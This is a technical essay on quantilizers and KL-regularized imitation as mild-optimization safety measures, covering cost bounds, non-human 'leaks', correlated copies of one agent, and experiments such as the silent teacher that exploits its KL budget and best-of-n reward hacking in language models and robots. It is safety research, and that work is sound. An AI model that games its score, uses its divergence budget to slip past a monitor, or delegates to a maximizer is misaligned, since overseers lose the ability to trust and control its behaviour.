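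A small TV does limit the damage if no action can cost more than some amount C. TV is the total probability that the model adds to actions beyond their human share, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h}[c] + C\cdot\mathrm{TV}.$$

For the broad model, the right-hand side is 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 101, which equals the model's actual average cost. To guarantee that imitation errors add no more cost than people already cause, TV would have to be at most 0.0001. The closest matches to opinion polls described earlier had a TV of about 0.06.

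The largest ratio of m(a) to h(a) is a more relevant measure. If no action is more than r times as likely under the model as among people, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most r/q times that of an action drawn from the human distribution. For the narrowed model r is 1.11, so the bound is only 11% looser than it would be with a perfect imitation. For the two models with leaks r is infinite, so this gives no bound. But nobody can measure r for free text, and it would be infinite even if the model's only error were a harmless one, such as a misspelling that no person would make.

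### The case that imitation errors make a quantilizer safer

Post-training discourages harmful responses, so a post-trained imitator may behave recklessly less often than people do. This helps if post-training reduces reckless plans by a larger proportion than skilled ones. Suppose the post-trained model gave 98.9% probability to ordinary plans, 1.09% to skilled ones and 0.01% to reckless ones. With q = 0.01, the score would be 2.01 and the cost 1, so the quantilizer would score nearly as well as the human version at a tenth of the cost.

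The evidence for this kind of suppression comes mostly from models' stated answers. Digital twins, for example, leaned towards socially acceptable attitudes. Suppression may also be too weak for the acts that matter most. The harmful plans a quantilizer selects are ones that score well, and if human raters judge plans in a similar way, they will approve of them too. Training would then remove rudeness and open cruelty but leave the persuasive mistakes. It could even remove skilled plans faster than these mistakes, since skilled plans are also unusual. If the model gave 0.1% each to skilled and reckless plans and the rest to ordinary ones, regaining a score of 2.1 would take a q of about 0.0027, and the cost would be 37.

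Pooling people's behaviour doesn't remove their individual errors from the distribution. The chess models averaged out such errors when they outplayed the weak players they had learned from, but they did so at a temperature close to zero, by choosing the most common move. Imagine 100 managers who each have a different bad habit and follow it half the time. Each habit has a probability of only 0.5% in the pooled distribution, so a model that takes the most common action avoids them all. Together the habits still hold half of the probability, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose only bad habits if they score higher than the other actions.

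Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that even a very advanced learner trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They also answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these arguments depend on some subroutine inside the imitator taking over the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals, which they consider implausible.

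A quantilizer needs a stronger result than their conclusion that plain imitation is "probably safe". It can make a catastrophe 1/q times as likely as imitation does, so the probability of catastrophe under imitation must be low enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by 1/q.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, a commenter on the paper objects that there are no data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining power over everyone else. An imitator with that much power would be extrapolating, and some people might well choose tyranny. The commenter still thinks imitation is likely to be safe, but only because it probably won't give an AI such power. Many imitators existing at once might also limit one another, though less so if most of them are copies of the same model.

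### The case that imitation errors make it more dangerous

#### Leaks that score well

The harm from a leak depends on how the leaked plans score. If the broad model's non-human plans scored 0 instead of 4, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would discard them all, and the cost would fall from 1,010 to 10. If they were ranked at random, they would keep their 1% share and add about 100 to the cost. Selection therefore removes gibberish that any sensible score would rank low, but increases the share of errors that score well. Plans containing an invented account number or a false claim about a supplier could easily score well.

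A non-human plan might also score well because the model has learned to plan. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn an approximation of the process behind them, including planning. The author concedes that mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless, but mainly worries that the model might learn superhuman planning, if a powerful planner is simpler to represent than a human one with all its limitations. Cohen and Hutter reject this argument, among others. If it is right, the leak would contain plans that work unusually well by some standard, and a quantilizer would be more likely to keep those than random mistakes.

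Delegation is a plausible example. An agent that only has to do well enough could do so by building a second agent that maximizes the score. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer avoids this if handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. This protection requires the imitator to give delegation as low a probability as people do. A model trained on a lot of text about automated agents might suggest delegating to one where a human clerk never would.

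Tests on recorded human decisions may also miss errors that appear only when the imitator acts for itself. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study control problems such as steering, where an action can take any value in a range. They prove that for some experts, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's own data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in stable systems, where small disturbances die away by themselves. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and it doesn't cover a language model that samples a whole plan before anyone acts on it. But it is a reason to distrust a low error on human records when the agent will act step by step.

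#### Missing caution

If the score ignores caution, a quantilizer may discard cautious behaviour no matter how faithful the model is, as with the thorough doctors in the clinic. But suppose the score rewards avoiding fraud, and 10% of clerks ring the supplier before they pay a suspicious invoice. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer over real clerks would always ring, but one over a model that rings only 0.1% of the time would ring in 1% of cases. Underrepresenting the cautious minority therefore does the most damage when the operator has correctly scored caution and expects the quantilizer to find it.

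The score may not include some of the value of caution. *When to use quantilization* lists conditions under which quantilizing could beat imitation on a real task, including that doing slightly better than a person is enough and that everything important appears in either the score or the demonstrations. The agent also must not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has noticed. A cautious minority may provide such a benefit by occasionally preventing a disaster, which no one records because it never happened. An imitator that drops this minority fails the condition before any selection takes place.

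#### Copies that fail together

The bound limits average harm but doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 offices each make one decision, with a 1% chance of choosing a reckless plan that does 100 units of harm. The average total is 1,000 units whether or not the decisions are independent. If 1,000 people decide independently, about ten of them are reckless, and the total has a standard deviation of about 315. When the offices instead use copies of one agent that always act alike, the total is zero 99% of the time and 100,000 the other 1%.

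Partial agreement is enough to matter. If σ² is the variance of one office's cost and ρ is the correlation between any two offices, the variance of the total for N offices is

$$N\sigma^2\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big).$$

With N = 1,000, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. People's mistakes are correlated too, since colleagues share training and rumours, but copies of a model share everything except their prompts and random draws. The random draws can make copies act differently only if the quantilizer's top share contains different plans. The Claude models nearly always gave the same survey answers each time they were given the same profile, so the draws might make copies differ very little.

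Simultaneous failure can also raise the average harm. A supplier can survive one late payment but perhaps not 1,000 on the same day. In principle, the bound covers this if we treat the decisions of all the offices as a single action. The probability that all 1,000 decisions are reckless is then 0.01 to the power of 1,000 for independent people, but 1% for identical copies. An operator can't detect this difference by checking only the distribution for a single office.

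Copies are also poor at checking one another. If each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a bad instruction, at least one objects 65% of the time. If ten copies of a model always agree, they object only 10% of the time, even though the model reproduces each person's 10% rate exactly.

#### Lowering q to recover performance

The narrowed model's scores are disappointing at q = 0.1, and the obvious remedy is to cut q to 0.01, which nearly doubles the average score. Without a leak, this only restores the human trade-off between score and cost. With the 0.01% leak, the score is almost the same as that of a quantilizer over people, but the cost is eleven times as high. Most of the extra cost comes from a plan that turns up in one decision out of 100, so an operator might make dozens of decisions before seeing anything wrong.

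*When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that plain imitation is best otherwise. We can apply this to the example by assuming that each unit of cost cancels 0.05 points of score.

| Base distribution | Net score of plain imitation | Best net score from quantilizing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.07 | 1.64, at q = 0.11 |
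| Narrowed model | 1.01 | 1.67, at q = 0.012 |
| Narrowed model with a leak | 0.96 | no q below 1 beats plain imitation |

Narrowing the model makes the best q much smaller. With a leak of one in 10,000, as in the third model, the operator would do best not to quantilize at all, but couldn't find this out from the scores, which keep rising as q falls.

### When the imitator can't do the task as a person would

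An imitator can also fail because it can't do what people do. Taylor gives the example of a Sudoku that a person and an AI can both solve, but by different methods. The AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid. Since it can't follow the person's reasoning, its imitations look like human attempts but usually don't solve the puzzle. A quantilizer that draws from them will rarely solve it either, unless q is tiny.

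Suppose the puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitator fills each one correctly 90% of the time, independently. It completes the grid correctly in about 0.5% of attempts, so a quantilizer needs around 200 samples to expect one solution. At 80% per square it needs about 70,000, so q must be about 1/70,000, and the bound then allows an expected cost 70,000 times that of the base distribution. The AI could solve the puzzle by its own method, but the base distribution gives that method almost no probability.

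An agent with a KL penalty, like the Diplomacy program piKL, might solve the Sudoku, because a high enough score can overcome the penalty. But we would have little assurance that it did so in a human way, and that assurance was the reason for imitating a person.

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a similar problem with a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person stacks them in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It therefore imitates the person most closely by knocking them over every time. Its TV distance from the person is 0.95 if it always knocks them over and 1 if it always stacks them slowly, because the person never stacks slowly. KL(m‖h) is about 3 nats if the robot always knocks them over and infinite if it ever stacks them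 slowly.

Slow stacking is what the person wants, even though it is a non-human output by the definition used here. A filter that removed everything people don't do would remove it, and a quantilizer over the closest imitation would knock the blocks over at every value of q. So non-human outputs aren't always harmful, but imitation offers no way to tell the useful ones from the dangerous ones.

Taylor suggests that something like "meeting halfway" might be necessary. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the scheme. Hugh, a person, always performs the task but tries to make his work look like the AI's. Arthur, the AI, tries to make his work look like Hugh's, and Eva, another AI, tries to tell them apart. For a Sudoku, Hugh might adopt a method that Arthur can also follow, making correct solutions common enough in Arthur's distribution for a quantilizer with a moderate q to find them.

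Arthur can learn a task this way only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to move. The scheme also takes a lot of Hugh's time. Eva gives some protection against leaks, since she would recognise an obviously catastrophic plan as Arthur's. But if such a plan appeared only once in 10,000 attempts, it would hardly affect how often Arthur fools her, so training would do little to remove it.

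### Jermyn's argument and the replies

Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a generative model gives little safety advantage over the model itself, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world, and for the same reason it is very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Prompting the model to imitate an extremely capable person makes both more likely.

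Taking the best of many samples goes further. The model might now write as a biologist more capable than any alive, as a living biologist on the best day of her career, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and brilliant biologist. Jermyn therefore identifies two dangers. The samples move further from what people ordinarily do, and they become more likely to come from something that isn't imitating a person at all. In the worked example, these dangers correspond to the reckless and non-human plans, which lie in the same tail as the skilled ones.

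Jermyn considers the gain from quantilizing too small for the number of samples it requires. The gain is log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 samples and 10 for 1,000. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed.

One reply is that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that optimize directly, since they are meant to be safer than those systems, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. In the worked example, a maximizer that could choose any of the four plans would always choose the non-human one, at a cost of 10,000. A quantilizer over the broad model with q = 0.1 has a cost of 1,010, which is much lower than the maximizer's but much higher than the 101 for plain imitation. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer is no better than the maximizer, because the leak fills the entire top 1%.

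According to the same reply, the trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than the danger that the training distribution was never safe. The example again supports this, at least for a large leak. Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 over real people multiplies the harm by ten, while replacing people with the broad model multiplies it by about a hundred. Another suggestion in the reply is to train a student model on the filtered outputs, which avoids drawing many samples for every decision. The student would need less compute to run, but it would be another imitator with its own errors.

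Another reply points out that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden cost, the amount by which the score overstates an action's true value. Jermyn agrees and doubts that any useful limit exists. Strictly, the theorem needs only a finite average cost, and experience gives some idea of that average for human behaviour, but not for a leak. Without a limit on cost, no leak is small enough to ignore. For example, if the non-human plan cost a million instead of 10,000, the narrowed model with a leak would cost 1,001 at q = 0.1.

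Another suggestion is to let the model improve gradually. *safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes agents that first learn from human attempts at a task, each labelled with how well it went, and then imitate the high-scoring ones. The agents later train on their own attempts too. The post proposes testing a quantilizing version, and warns that if this training continues long enough, the agent might come to treat deception as both normal and rewarding. Possible safeguards include human feedback and keeping a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from humans.

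Without the feedback, this could go wrong quickly. In the worked example, quantilizing the human distribution at q = 0.1 makes the first round of outputs 10% reckless. If the model then imitates those outputs without error, the second round is entirely reckless. If half of the data stays human and the rest comes from the latest round, the second round is 55% reckless and the third entirely so. Keeping half of the data human limits the accumulated amplification only when q is above 0.5, and the limit is then a factor of 1/(2q − 1).

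Jermyn thinks gradual improvement is better than asking directly for a superhuman model, and that it might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI. But he finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model, in which case no single step would look alarming.

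## Experiments that optimize against an imitation of humans

The worked example used invented numbers, and few researchers have measured what selection does to a real imitation of human behaviour. The most direct test is still from 2019, when Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people doing simple computer tasks. Later experiments mostly use KL penalties or take the best of several samples.

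### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey set up three tasks in which the agent's score differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right at every moment. In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling, but the score measures how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's points, while the real aim also penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

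| Task | Human recordings | What the full optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation, on the real aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, no substantial gain at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

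To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recordings by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy the players' moves in those recordings. The description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the published results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

The quantilizers did better than the full optimizers on the real aim in all three tasks. But plain imitation did about as well as most of the quantilizers or better, so their advantage came mainly from imitating people rather than from selection.

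The results also don't match the theory. Only Video Pinball met the theorem's condition that the part of the aim missing from the score can never be positive. Yet quantilizing did worse than imitation there, and lowering q did not consistently raise even the game score. Lack of data may be one reason, since the network had 38 pinball recordings to learn from at q = 0.1 and about four at q = 0.01. A quantilizer that draws many samples from an existing imitator avoids this problem but inherits the imitator's errors.

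Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Human attempts that leaned forward also tended to hop well, so the recordings with the highest scores were better than average. A quantilizer should help in cases like this, where the score is a good guide within the range of human behaviour and fails only at extremes that people avoid.

However, the Hopper agents weren't strictly quantilizers. For each of three joints, a network predicted how likely a player was to push backwards (−1), not push (0) or push forwards (+1), and the agent applied the average. If half of the players would push forwards and half backwards, the average is no push at all. If 70% would push forwards and the rest wouldn't push, the agent applies a force of 0.7, which no player could have produced with the keys. Averaging therefore removes the variety in human play and adds non-human outputs.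 The theorem gives no protection against actions that have zero probability under the base distribution.

### Close to the imitator, far from people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study agents that maximize a reward while a KL limit keeps them near an imitator. Training the imitator makes KL(h‖m) small, where h is the human distribution and m is the imitator's. The limit on the agent makes KL(π‖m) small, where π is the agent's distribution. The operator wants KL(π‖h) to be small, but this doesn't follow from the other two being small.

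The proof needs only two actions. Suppose a person always takes the first and never the second. The imitator takes the second 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\|m) = -\ln 0.995 \approx 0.005,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|m)=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|h)=\infty.$$

The same happens for any smaller positive probability, so a more accurate imitator doesn't solve the problem unless it is perfect. The infinite value means only that the agent sometimes does what the person never does. How often it can do so depends on its KL budget. Making an action certain when the imitator gives it probability p requires a KL budget of ln(1/p), which is about 5.3 nats for p = 0.5%.

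Limiting total variation distance (TV) would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that under a TV limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could assign 1% probability to a plan that no person would choose. A KL limit at least rules out any plan to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

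### Why a careful learner can't rule out strange behaviour

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses its main theorem to argue that even a good imitator may give non-human actions enough probability for a reasonable budget to cover them. The theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. Each extra bit needed to write an explanation as a program halves its initial weight.

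Take any explanation that fits the human's past behaviour. It has a rival that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the human will start maximizing the agent's reward. Until the event occurs, no data can tell the two apart, so their relative weights stay where they started. If the rival needs Δ more bits, the imitator must give the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about

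$$2^{-\Delta},$$

and the agent can switch to that behaviour for at most Δ ln 2 nats. With Δ = 20, the probability is about one in a million and the cost is about 14 nats.

Δ is small when both the reward and the new event are simple to describe. For example, a clerk's records might contain thousands of invoices but none in a particular currency. However many ordinary invoices the learner sees, it can't rule out a simple rule that applies only to that currency. An agent could imitate the clerk until such an invoice arrived, then use its whole KL budget at once.

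More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

This ideal learner would need unlimited computation, so no real system is one. A language model might rule out strange behaviour because its training generalizes in a human-like way, or because it is overconfident. The theorem shows that better reasoning about uncertainty wouldn't by itself remove the problem.

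### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument using the pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B as the imitator. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program rated each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

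The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers built this limit into the agent because the usual fixed penalty per token hadn't worked well. Either the penalty had little effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, or it was so strong that the agent didn't learn anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small to allow the change in spacing, and the teacher was silent less reliably, but it still used almost all of the budget trying to be.

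Most of the agent's divergence from the imitator came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token halved, so an operator watching that figure would have thought the agent was closer to the imitator.

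GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the pretrained model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over those of the 20-nat agents 89%.

The experiment had no human teachers for comparison, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue from the size of the budget. Ten nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator would do in only about one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the imitator. This is plausible, but broken transcripts with blank lines may make silent teachers more common in web data than in classrooms.

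They also acknowledge that the experiment supports only some steps of their argument. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there, but not that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are usually simple, which the theorem also relies on.

### What applies to quantilizers

A KL limit restricts the average of ln(π/m) over the agent's actions, while a quantilizer caps π/m at 1/q for every action. The average can be small even when the ratio for one action is very large, so policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently.

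Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend another measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|m) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{m(a)} - 1.$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that keeps exactly the top tenth of the imitator's probability has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the imitator, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a total variation distance of 0.9. Suppose that other agents each have to stay within only one of these three limits, and that the imitator takes some disastrous action once in a million decisions.

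| Limit on the agent | Highest possible probability of the disastrous action |
|---|---|
| No action more than 10 times as likely (quantilizer) | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 20% |
| TV of at most 0.9 | 90% |

The budgets in the silent-teacher experiment were also much looser than this. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000, and 20 nats to about one in 485 million. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a quantilizer that ranks whole conversations once with q = 0.1. If the imitator wrote a completely silent conversation once in 22,000 attempts, this quantilizer would choose one at most once in 2,200. But if it quantilized each of the teacher's replies separately, five replies would allow 11.5 nats in total, more than the 10-nat budget.

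The two-action proof applies fully to quantilizers, because q also limits only the distance from the imitator. In that example, a quantilizer with q = 0.005 would always take the action the person never takes if the score ranked it higher. The theorem about new situations applies less strongly. If a strange strategy has a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most one time in 10,000, whereas an agent with a 14-nat budget could choose it every time. However, there may be many such strategies, and their probabilities add up.

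Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to the situations an agent gets into as well as the actions it takes, since one small steering error can put a car in the wrong lane for the next minute. One of their tests used simulated traffic, with a standard model of human driving as the starting point. The agent was scored on average speed, but the real aim was to reduce total commuting time. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive as people do, but an agent that optimized speed alone made commutes longer than the human model did. With the penalty, the agent made them shorter. The penalty also prevented this kind of failure in their tests on blood glucose, pandemic policy and RLHF. These results are encouraging for mild optimization, though they don't show whether the starting model matches people.

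### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the human's behaviour. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Cautious imitator |
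|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Ring the supplier | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Pay an invented account | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probability for an action, m(a), is never higher than the clerks' probability, h(a). A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the clerks. This would also restore the quantilizer's bound, because an agent that keeps its probabilities below m(a)/q also keeps them below h(a)/q.

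The proposal remains untested because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. The imitator might ask for help constantly in unfamiliar situations, although Cohen, Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that the requests become rare over time. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible explanations, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

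### When the imitator is too certain

Experimental evidence supports that reluctance. Separately trained networks can all be overconfident in situations missing from their training data, and then their predictions won't differ enough to trigger a request for help. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that predict an expert's movements as a bell curve. The curve should widen in unfamiliar situations, where the network has little data on what the expert would do, but its spread shrank almost to nothing. Combining several networks did not fully prevent this.

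The narrow predictions damaged learning. An agent trained with a KL penalty pays a cost for moving away from the imitator's mean μ₀, and for bell curves this cost includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where μ is the agent's mean and σ₀ is the imitator's spread. Moving 0.1 away from the imitator costs 0.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 50 nats when it is 0.01. The agent therefore has to copy the imitator most closely where the imitator's guesses are worst.

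Rudner and colleagues tested this on a simulated hand that had to open a door, using 25 expert demonstrations. They gave every version of the imitator the same mean predictions and changed only the spread around them. Following the mean predictions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. When the spread came from ordinary neural networks, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time. When it came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Setting a minimum spread for the networks didn't solve the problem.

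The same error would affect a quantilizer differently. A narrow imitator doesn't make the quantilizer's cap stricter, but it leaves almost no alternatives to choose from. If the imitator is nearly certain of one poor action, the quantilizer will usually take it too, so narrowness does harm here even without a leak or a faulty score.

The remedy that worked for the door gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar situations, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues warn about. The door task was simulated, so the agent could try strange movements and fail without harm. Its score depended only on whether the door opened, which left little to exploit. If the score were unreliable, an operator would want an uncertain agent to stop and ask instead of exploring.

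### Recent tests of selection

No published experiment seems to have quantilized a language model's outputs, or taken the best of many, and then measured how far the result moved from what people do. Studies of best-of-n selection usually measure the distance from the model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that taking the best of n samples is close to the best possible trade-off between beating the model's ordinary responses and staying near the model in KL divergence. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, likewise define distortion as the divergence from the model's original distribution. If no scores are tied, this divergence is

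$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. It is the same for a model that imitates people perfectly and for one that writes only nonsense, so it can't reveal whether selection has favoured non-human outputs.

Other work measures whether selection makes the outputs better or worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as n grows, the score of the selected response keeps rising while its true quality rises and then collapses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes such failures to scores that are accurate only for a model's typical responses, and proposes penalizing responses whose scores are uncertain. Its tests used mathematics and reasoning problems, where the goal is a correct answer.

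Research on driving, like the search experiments in chess, Go and Diplomacy, comes closer to measuring human likeness. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a KL penalty for departing from a learned model of human driving, because rewards for reaching a destination and avoiding collisions can produce unnatural acceleration and overly sharp turns. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also uses a KL penalty, but takes the divergence in the other direction, which penalizes an occasional non-human manoeuvre only lightly.

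The closest recent test of selection with a faulty score involves robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 candidate movements at each step from a robot control model. A simulator predicted each movement's result and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot made the highest-scoring movement. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as wrong object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

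Across 60 tasks, choosing from 75 candidates instead of taking the first raised the average rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. But selection made outcomes worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

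Rejecting every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. On the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed this check and were selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A larger pool contains more movements whose danger the simulator misses, and some of them score very well.

Choosing movements at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, worked somewhat better than always taking the top one. For the two kinds of error in the arm's response, the best settings raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points. A quantilizer also chooses at random, but gives each of the best qN candidates equal probability. Khattar and colleagues did not try this, nor did they compare the selected movements with what a person would have done.
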